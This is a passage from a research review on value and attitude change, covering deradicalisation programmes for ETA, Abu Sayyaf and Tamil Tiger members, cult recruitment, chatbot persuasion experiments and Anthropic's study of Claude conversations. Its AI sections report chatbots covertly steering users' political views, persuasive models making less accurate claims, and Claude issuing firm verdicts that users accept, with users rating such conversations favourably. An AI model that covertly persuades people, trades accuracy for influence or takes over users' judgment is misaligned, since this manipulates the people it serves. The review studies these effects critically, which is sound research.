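| Income | About 9% higher | – |
| Total work, food security, life satisfaction | No significant difference | – |
| Household consumption | No significant difference | Weak evidence of an increase |
| How well off people felt compared with others | Lower | Weak evidence of an increase |

The higher income suggests that people changed their behaviour as well as their answers to questions about religion. Bryan and colleagues think the teaching may have made people more persistent in pursuing their goals, but they treat this explanation as exploratory. If so, people may have earned more without coming to care more about money or God.

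The later results are harder to reconcile with a lasting change in values. The difference in religious intensity had disappeared by 30 months, while some people had kept their new denomination. Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern in American surveys, where affiliations changed more lastingly than private attitudes. Someone who joins a Protestant congregation keeps meeting its members each week, even if her faith has returned to its former strength. But she may have changed what she means by being devout, which a scale of intensity would not measure.

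Nearly all the households were already Christian, so the programme mostly encouraged them to take more seriously a faith they already professed, much as Rokeach encouraged American students to take equality more seriously. This is still the best experimental evidence on religious teaching, and it shows a real effect that partly faded within two and a half years.

### Leaving a violent group without a change of mind

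People who leave a violent group are often said to have reformed, which can mean either disengagement or deradicalization. Disengagement is leaving the group or giving up violence, while deradicalization is giving up the beliefs and values that justified the violence. A fighter who loses a leg may disengage without changing their views.

Kruglanski and colleagues (2014) collected accounts from people who had left the Basque separatist group ETA or Abu Sayyaf, an Islamist group in the Philippines. The political scientist Fernando Reinares conducted the interviews that the ETA accounts come from. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what each person reported.

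| Who left | Reason given | What probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| A senior member of Abu Sayyaf | Disgust at kidnapping civilians for ransom, and missing his family and profession | His judgment of the group, and the weight he gave to other goals |
| An ETA prisoner | Reading the Gospels and repenting of violence | A belief about what God requires, or a terminal value |
| An ETA member after the Basques gained autonomy | Violence would never win full independence | A belief about means |
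| An ETA member after three years | He had done his fair share | His own role, but not his view of violence |
| An ETA member nearing 40 | He wanted to marry and live a normal life | His circumstances and immediate priorities |

The man who had done his fair share insisted that "my way of thinking about the armed struggle hasn't changed in the least". A count of former fighters who stay out of trouble would still include him as a success, along with the prisoner who repented.

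Kruglanski and colleagues explain both joining and leaving by a "quest for significance", a desire to matter in other people's eyes and one's own. Humiliation or failure strengthens this desire. Through an ideology, people come to see violence as a way to satisfy it, and they neglect other goals, such as a family or career. They leave when they decide that violence is wrong or ineffective, or when the neglected goals become important to them again. In this theory, the desire for significance stays the same, so most of the change is instrumental.

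Some evidence supports the theory. Detained Tamil Tigers who had recently felt more shame, anger and insignificance also expressed more support for violence. But detention may cause shame, and people who support a defeated cause have special reason to feel it. The theory may also have the problem that Ammann identified in the case of Garry and poetry, because almost any purpose can be called a way of seeking significance, even if the person cares about the purpose for its own sake.

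In several Muslim countries, governments have had clerics meet detainees and argue that Islam forbids attacks on unarmed civilians. Two Egyptian groups renounced violence under the influence of their own leaders. The leaders of one published 25 volumes urging their followers to abandon violence, and a former commander of the other toured prisons to argue for the same change. The clerics and leaders accept the prisoners' devotion to God and try to change what the prisoners think it requires. Like moral reframing, their arguments could succeed completely without giving anyone a new terminal value.

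### The Sri Lankan programme

Sri Lanka provides more systematic evidence. The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state until the army defeated them in May 2009. The government then sent more than 10,000 former members through a rehabilitation programme, where staff separated leaders from followers. The detainees took classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, received counselling, and met Tamil businesspeople, athletes and film stars who had succeeded without violence. The programme included no religious debate because the Tigers' cause was nationalist.

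In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2017) report two studies of this programme and call them the first empirical assessment of deradicalization. The details in the table come from Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | 490 detainees in the full programme | 179 former fighters after release |
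| Comparison group | 111 detainees in a minimal version | 144 Tamils who had not joined the uprising |
| Timing | Start and end of one year | Once, after release |
| Result | Support for extremism fell more in the main group | Former fighters expressed less extremism than similar people in the community |

In the first study, five questions measured support for violent extremism and 11 measured shame, humiliation and feelings of insignificance. Webber and colleagues found that extremism fell where the programme gave people lasting ways to earn significance. However, former fighters who stayed in touch with one another held more extreme views than those who did not. As with recruits to the Unification Church, people's views were correlated with those of the people they associated with, although it is unclear which came first.

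The first study is more informative than a simple before-and-after comparison, because both groups had lost the war. If defeat alone had changed people's minds, support for violence should have fallen equally in both. But the researchers did not assign detainees to the two groups at random. Staff may have given the full programme to people who already seemed cooperative, or tried harder to make the right answers clear to that group.

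The detainees also had a strong reason to give those answers. IRIN, a humanitarian news agency, reports in *Sri Lanka* that former fighters had to complete rehabilitation to qualify for an amnesty, and otherwise faced terrorism charges. It also reports that the Tigers had conscripted many of them. Someone who never believed in the cause can, without giving up any value, express less support for it each month as she becomes more confident that the war is over.

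In the second study, former fighters ended up less extreme than their neighbours. This is odd because the programme was supposed to undo the Tigers' influence, and that alone should have left the two groups about equally extreme. The programme's training and mentors may have given the former fighters something their neighbours lacked. The difference may also have had nothing to do with the programme, if the former fighters knew more about the harm war does or were more cautious in an interview because the state had once detained them.

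The questions also don't show whether people had stopped wanting a Tamil state. Support for armed struggle is an attitude towards a method, so a woman might want independence as much as ever but reject violence because the last war ended in disaster. Webber and colleagues acknowledge that people with ties to other former fighters might return to extremism if calls for a separate state revived. That fear is reasonable if people still wanted a separate state and only its prospects had changed.

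Some individual accounts describe a deeper change. Sapan News' *What has a little-known post-war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) reports on Kopiga, a former Tiger who finished the programme in 2010. She studied for school-leaving exams and learned first aid. More than 15 years later, she credits the programme with changing her attitude towards civilians and helping her find a decent job. Her account is good evidence that the change lasted, but it doesn't show how common such changes were or how much of hers was due to the job.

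### Sacred values among supporters of militant groups

In the bargaining experiments, offers of money sometimes hardened opposition to a compromise over sacred values. Researchers have since studied such values among people who support militant violence. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) surveyed 535 young Muslim men in Barcelona. Of those who said they were willing to take part in or assist jihadist violence, 38 agreed to have a brain scan.

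These men were more willing to fight and die for their sacred values than for other values. The researchers had them play a computer ball-throwing game in which the other players stopped throwing to some of the men, to make them feel left out. The excluded men became more willing to fight for causes they had not considered sacred, and their brain activity when thinking about those causes became more like their activity for sacred ones.

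Nobody had given the men an argument for these causes, so feeling rejected may itself make a value seem more absolute. That could help explain why friendships and humiliation matter in recruitment. But the researchers measured only what the men said they would do, minutes after a game. The game may have made them briefly angry without changing what they cared about.

A second study, *Neuroimaging 'Will to Fight' for Sacred Values* (2019) by Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, scanned 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported a group associated with al-Qaeda. When they considered fighting for sacred values, they showed less activity in brain regions that earlier research had linked to weighing costs. The men then saw ratings that supposedly came from their peers. When these peers seemed less willing to fight, the men tended to become less willing too.

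This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to prevent violence, because people became less willing to fight for a sacred value without anyone attacking the value. It also fits the distinction between disengagement and deradicalization, since someone can hold a cause as sacred as before but decide that their community doesn't expect them to die for it.

### What reoffending rates can show

Governments often judge deradicalization programmes by how many participants return to violence. CREST's *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* found that relapse appears uncommon. But the rate may have been low without the programme. If only 5 per cent of released militants would reoffend without help, a programme that has no effect can still report a 95 per cent success rate.

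The rarity of reoffending also makes real effects hard to detect. Suppose a programme halves the rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and a researcher compares 200 participants with 200 similar people who did not take part. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 200) = 0.019

The expected difference of 0.025 is only 1.3 times as large, so the study would usually miss it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the researcher would need about 900 people in each group. Few countries have that many former militants to study, and in those that do, researchers can rarely find a comparison group.

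Saudi officials said in 2010 that 25 of about 120 former Guantánamo detainees had returned to militancy after going through the kingdom's programme. This figure does not show whether the programme helped, because nobody knows how many would have returned without it. Such figures also leave out people the authorities have not caught, and may include people who reoffended in other ways. Most importantly, they measure whether people stopped taking part in militancy (disengagement), not whether their views changed (deradicalization).

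### The state of programme evaluation

The quality of the evidence has improved only slowly. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) screened 11,836 studies published up to 2019 and found only 17 with sufficiently robust evaluations of programmes for people who were already radicalised. Deradicalisation was harder to carry out and less effective, on average, than helping people disengage and reintegrate. Evaluators more often reported success with education, job training and social activities than with religious lessons or online challenges to extremist ideas. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 led to largely the same conclusions.

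One would expect this if circumstances and relationships are easier to change than deep commitments. However, the programmes did not all have the same aims. It is easier to establish that someone has found a job than that they have given up an ideology, so the difference may be partly due to how demanding the tests were. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues also warn that serious weaknesses in the 17 studies limit confidence in their findings.

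Other reviews are similarly cautious. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, examined 34 studies of work with violent extremists in prison and called the evidence "very poor". *Non-criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural radicalisation* (Lewis and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in work with young people. Researchers know more about what helps such programmes run smoothly than about whether they change the people who take part.

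Deradicalisation programmes have no agreed definition of success. *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners in Europe and North America, who differed in how they understood the main terms, which methods they used and whether they measured results. Earlier research suggests that only about half of practitioners assess participants' progress with standard tools or criteria set in advance. *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* found that success was judged mostly by the people who ran, supported or evaluated the programmes. Even so, many of the programmes missed their objectives, and some increased the risk of stigma and alienation.

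A planned meta-analysis, described in *Protocol: Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation* (2025), will separate changes in thinking from changes in conduct. CREST's *Guide to deradicalisation disengagement programming* treats changed attitudes as only one of several routes out of violence. This approach is sensible for public safety, but it gives governments less reason to collect the evidence needed here on whether people who leave have come to care about different things.

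### Who ends up in the samples

The people in these studies are unusual in ways that can make deep change look either more or less common than it is. Suppose 1,000 people attend a religious workshop, 40 are members two years later, and 30 of those say that it transformed their values. A researcher who interviews only members will hear this from 75 per cent of them. If everyone else was unaffected, the workshop transformed the values of only 3 per cent of attendees. Estimating the workshop's effect from the members who remained is an example of survivorship bias.

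Former members can give the impression that cults control people's minds. In the late 1970s, a large share of the people in the early organisations for worried families were parents of Moonies, and many therapists based their view of all cults on this one group. People who leave quietly and regret nothing have little reason to contact such an organisation. Those who seek help are more likely to have had a bad experience, and may find it easier to say that the group controlled their minds than that they made a mistake.

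Selection also affects who enters a group in the first place. Someone who joins a demanding religion may have cared more about spiritual matters than her friends did years before anyone approached her. If a researcher later compares her with them,

observed difference = difference before joining + change caused by the group

Barker used control groups to help estimate the first part, and Galanter used repeated tests to distinguish joiners from people who had attended the same workshops and left. Neither method can fully remove the effect of unmeasured differences.

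The most committed members of violent movements may be dead, in hiding or unwilling to talk. Former fighters who agree to interviews are more likely to have put the conflict behind them, which makes deradicalization look easier. The men who agreed to brain scans in Barcelona were unusual in a different way, because they were willing to tell researchers that they supported violence.

The Philippine trial largely avoided these problems by assigning communities at random and comparing everyone it set out to reach, including people who stopped attending. Prison programmes with more applicants than places could do something similar by offering the places by lottery. Interviewers with no influence over anyone's release would then question both groups months after they went home. They would need to ask separately whether people still wanted the movement's goal, whether they thought violence could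 achieve it, and whether they would ever fight for it again.

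## Experiments with AI chatbots

In experiments with AI chatbots, researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to talk with the same chatbot, change its aim by rewriting its instructions, and record every word. Researchers who study cults or militant groups can rarely decide who hears the message or find out exactly what recruiters said. Since 2024, chatbot experiments have produced a lot of evidence on beliefs and political attitudes, and a little on values.

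### Beliefs and political attitudes

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) drew attention to persuasion experiments with chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief was still weaker two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI dialogues. Costello and others have since found that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories too.

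Conversations with AI chatbots can also change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, and the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that chatbots shifted support between candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections by more than video advertisements usually do. These voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear advantage for conversation over one generic message. In the much larger British study, however,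 conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were less persuasive than those given only this basic instruction. Across all the versions in the study, the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

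More persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it did not. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on this study and the election study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

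A later experiment directly varied how much information the AI gave. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

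These results suggest that chatbots mainly change beliefs. But the researchers did not measure values, so some listeners' priorities may have shifted as well.

The table shows how long the effects lasted. The first three rows come from the comparison with human experts and the last from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues.

| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions after talking with AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
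| Policy opinions after talking with a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, no different from chance |
| Donation to charity from a £1 bonus, after talking with AI | 21 pence more | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |
| Attitudes to social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |

The 2025 study fits this pattern, since 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Trials of human campaigners have found similar fading. The donations also show that a chatbot can change behaviour on the day without changing what people do months later.

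All these figures depend on people sitting down for an argument. Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 American voters to use a working AI assistant they had built. For some of them, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Among other participants, a single open argument on the same subject moved attitudes by 0.36. Four in ten users of the covert version never encountered the subject, but the estimated effect on those who heard its arguments was still only 0.07.

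### Making moral judgments stricter or more lenient

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgments. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For each one, participants rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

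The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people the chatbot pushed in both directions.

| | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

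Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew over the two weeks, with Cohen's d rising from 1.58 to 2.27 for strictness and from 0.74 to 1.04 for leniency. But these numbers appear to be the standard deviations of the changes, because dividing the average changes by them reproduces the paper's significance levels. If so, Cohen's d fell from about 0.79 to 0.65 for strictness and from about 0.54 to 0.51 for leniency. Ratings moved slightly further over the two weeks, but by no more than chance would explain.

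The chatbot's rule creates a more serious problem. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and an unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one even if nobody says anything. Likewise, an unusually low rating is likely to be followed by a higher one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean:

expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

where m is the average rating and r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If m is 5.5 and r is 0.8, an act first rated 7.5 will on average get 7.1 the second time. That is almost exactly the fall the researchers observed when the chatbot argued for leniency. Because it always pushed high ratings down and low ones up, regression to the mean would look like successful persuasion.

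The steady average after unrelated conversations does not rule this out, because those scenarios included both high and low first ratings, so falls and rises would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the scenarios by first rating and compared those that had started at similar levels. Straight after the conversation, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had argued for a change, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

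Teng and colleagues have weaker evidence for a lasting effect. Over the next two weeks, between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the unrelated rounds fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They interpret this as lasting persuasion, but it also means the gap between the two narrowed. If the chatbot lowered ratings by half a point at once, and the comparison ratings fell by half a point over the next two weeks, both would end up at the same level and nothing would remain of the chatbot's effect. Testing for a lasting effect requires comparing the total change from the first rating to the third, which the paper does not report for these matched groups.

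Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the rise in low ratings. It could raise 3.19 to 4.67 by itself only if the correlation between ratings two weeks apart were as low as about 0.4, so some of the shift towards strictness probably lasted. A safer design would have chosen the chatbot's direction at random, so that it sometimes pushed a high rating higher. It would also have included a chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side, since five minutes of thought may be enough to moderate an extreme judgment.

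These ratings are verdicts on particular acts, so this report counts them as attitudes, despite the paper's title. The chatbot was instructed to bring up matters such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. Someone who comes to think that the manager was under pressure may judge the promotion less harshly without caring any less about fairness. The change also did not spread reliably to the closely related question of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on those answers, but it had disappeared after two weeks.

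### Rules and consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by assigning the direction of persuasion at random. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again.

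In every dilemma, someone considers doing harm. In ten of them the harm would bring a greater benefit, and in the other ten it would not. Comparing the answers gives each person two scores, by a method that Conway and Gawronski introduced in 2013:

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

where C is the share of harmful acts the person rejects when the benefit is too small, I is the share she rejects when the benefit is larger, U is her inclination to judge by consequences, and D is her inclination to judge by rules. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts with small benefits and five out of ten with large ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83.

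The two groups started out alike. Right after the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based model scored higher on D (Cohen's d = 0.90), and people who had talked with the consequence-based model scored higher on U (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 on D and 0.73 on U. Regression to the mean cannot explain these differences, because people were randomly assigned to a model. The effects are also large compared with most other effects on values or attitudes measured after a similar delay.

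These scores are closer to value priorities than Teng and colleagues' ratings, since they reflect how people settle a conflict between avoiding harm and doing good across many cases. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times and had discussed every one with the model, so two weeks later some may have remembered what they had decided, or an argument about that case. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to reduce such memories and describe the change as deep internalisation. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether the change was internalised. The first experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without AI, and 34 of the original 160 participants did not complete it.

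The second experiment came closer to testing whether changes in values spread to other issues. It involved 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without AI. Afterwards, everyone rated their willingness to vote for 11 policies that the chatbots had not been asked to discuss, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the torture of terrorists. People who had talked with the rule-based model scored 0.77 higher on D than those who had no AI. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this increase reduced stated willingness to vote for all 11 policies, by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the consequence-based model, though it raised U by 0.67.

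The estimates for policies are indirect effects, which the researchers obtained by multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = model's effect on D × association between D and the policy rating

Random assignment supports the first number but not the second. People who score high on D may oppose abortion or euthanasia for other reasons, such as religion, so the indirect effect could be negative even if talking with the model changed no one's view of the policy. A comparison of the groups' average policy ratings would be stronger evidence, but the paper's main results do not include one.

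The direction of the results is also puzzling. The rule-based model supposedly made people less willing to vote for firearm restrictions, the death penalty, legal abortion and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who judge by rules prefer to leave things as they are, because supporting a change could make them responsible for a wrong. However, a person who rejects all 20 harmful acts gets the highest possible D, whatever their reason. The model may therefore have just made people more likely to say no, first to the dilemmas and then to the policies. Everyone rated the policies in the same session, so we can't tell whether any effect lasted.

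### Value priorities after a conversation that was not meant to persuade

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the only one of the three 2026 studies to use Schwartz's values. Its 200 American participants each gave written advice on three real dilemmas, including whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, they answered 19 questions from a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The questions were different each time, so participants couldn't repeat earlier answers from memory.

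Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model had instructions to help them think without promoting any value or recommending a decision. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations. No one used AI for the third dilemma.

The researchers scored how much each person favoured personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) over social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). Right after the conversations, this score had risen 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more in the three chat groups than in the group that read the fixed text. By the end of the third dilemma, these differences were close to zero.

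Most of the initial shift came from self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement. People rated nearly every value as slightly more important, so correcting for each person's average rating made concern for others appear to fall, although people did not report caring much less about others.

The gap disappeared partly because the comparison group, which had not chatted, also changed. The chat groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points on the questionnaire's scale, while the comparison group rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the change in the gap. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small lasting effect.

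Even so, Russo and colleagues would expect this pattern if the conversations made personal values more accessible without making them more important. The median session took 29 minutes, and the third round only about six. An effect that fades so quickly is unlikely to be a change in what people care about for its own sake. It could still affect a decision someone makes during the conversation, and people often ask chatbots for help when they are making a decision.

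### Why verdicts lasted and priorities did not

| | Teng and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's task | Change a rating | Argue from rules or consequences | Help without taking sides |
| Outcome | Verdicts on the acts discussed | Inclinations, from verdicts on the dilemmas discussed | General value priorities |
| Comparison | Unrelated conversations | The other chatbot | A fixed text on the same dilemma |
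| Immediate effect (d) | About 0.8 for strictness, 0.5 for leniency | 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.37 to 0.51 |
| Later effect | Probably some after two weeks | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks | Near zero within minutes |

The effect sizes are not directly comparable, because Teng and colleagues' figures measure change within the same people and the others measure differences between groups. However, this difference in measurement can't explain such a large contrast in duration.

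One explanation is that changes in people's judgments about particular cases last longer than changes in their priorities. Someone who has talked through a case may remember her conclusion and see no reason to reconsider it, whereas a general questionnaire does not remind her of the case or the arguments. If so, chatbots can have a fairly lasting effect on what people think about particular acts without changing their values much.

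The other explanation is that the effects of deliberate persuasion last longer than those of accidental influence. Teng's and Lyu's chatbots argued in a consistent direction, while Rahman's were meant not to. If a chatbot had spent the same time arguing for ambition over loyalty, participants' priorities might also have stayed changed. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv's programme gives this idea some support, because it openly promoted concern for others and participants' general priorities were still different four weeks later.

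An experiment could separate the two by having everyone discuss the same dilemmas, such as the job in another city, with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for personal ambition, argue for commitments to other people, or help without taking a side. Two weeks later, participants would take a seemingly unrelated survey in which they judge the same dilemmas, judge new ones with the same conflict, and complete a full values questionnaire. The table shows how the two groups that heard opposing arguments should differ.

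| What explains the contrast | Same dilemmas | New dilemmas | Value priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts last longer than priorities | Different | Little difference | Little difference |
| Deliberate persuasion lasts longer than side effects | Different | Different | Different |

If the groups differed on the new dilemmas but not in their general priorities, people would have learned a way to handle one kind of conflict without changing their values more widely. The group whose chatbot took no side would show how much of any change came from discussion alone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lasting difference of 0.2 between two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each, eight times as many as Rahman and colleagues had.

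## Observed use of chatbots and recommendation feeds

In the chatbot experiments, researchers chose the subject and told the chatbot what to do. In everyday use, people bring their own problems, and some ask the chatbot to decide for them. Researchers can use records of real conversations to estimate how often this happens, but they can't measure its effect on people without a control group. They have better evidence on recommendation feeds, which determine the posts and videos that billions of people see, because they have randomly assigned thousands of users to altered feeds.

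### What people ask Claude to decide

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for three risks: distorted beliefs, value judgments handed to the AI, and actions that do not express the user's values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude might lead her to believe, wrongly, that the forest is only scrubland. She might let Claude decide whether jobs matter more than nature. Or she might submit a public comment that Claude wrote for her and that misstates her view.

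A small AI model first discarded conversations in which these risks hardly arise, such as most requests for computer code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, occasionally asking Claude's opinion counted as mild, regularly asking it to rule on right and wrong as moderate, and systematically relying on its moral judgment as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

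| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments handed to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not express the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

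These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings of 50 conversations with one human reader's. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, so the check does not show how often Claude wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so once in 5,000 conversations, those errors would make up about 40 per cent of the severe cases involving value judgments.

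The ratings also measure potential harm, not actual harm. A user who leaves all moral questions to Claude counts as a severe case even if Claude's answers agree with her values. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a patient's dependence on a doctor, which creates potential for harm even when the doctor gives good advice.

In many of the severe cases involving value judgments, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave firm verdicts, and users rarely objected. Accepting such a verdict may change a user's beliefs about a partner without changing the user's values.

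The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgments. They consider these figures a lower bound, since users may regret something without telling Claude. This method is especially poor at detecting changed values, because a user whose values have changed would judge Claude's advice by the new ones and might not regret following it.

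Sharma and colleagues could not follow the same person from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether any change lasted.

### Approval and the rise over time

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied their classification to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation.

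These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and people may be more likely to rate a conversation that went unusually well or badly. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked Claude's warmth rather than its readiness to decide for them. The pattern was similar across topics, which suggests it isn't just a result of personal conversations getting better ratings than failed attempts at coding.

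Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, and above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers identified actions against users' values partly by signs of regret. People who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about it. Sharma and colleagues also report low approval for distorted value judgments, but they had no confirmed example to check that classification against.

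Developers often use human ratings to build a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and helps to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often Claude took over the user's judgment. The preference model therefore neither favoured nor discouraged such answers, although users appeared to like them.

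The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise was too gradual to be explained entirely by Anthropic's release of two new models shortly before then. The risk also rose within the topics where it was highest, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the rise either. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings.

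The share of rated conversations that carry a moderate or severe risk could rise without any change in those conversations. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 500 are complaints about simple mistakes and 40 carry such a risk. If better models reduce the complaints to 300 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 800 and the risky share rises from 4 to 5 per cent.

### Feeds and political attitudes

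During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what users saw. They replaced the algorithm's selection with a chronological feed in one experiment, and reduced reshared posts or removed political advertisements in others. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

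Turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its effects. In a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the views of people who had already been using it. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

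Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. By the end, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. Turning off the algorithm does not remove these accounts from a user's feed, which may also explain the 2020 results. But people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently for other reasons, such as a stronger desire for control.

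People in the experiment who switched to the algorithm also gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Schwartz's warning about such answers applies, since someone who sees more posts about crime may simply come to think that crime is rising.

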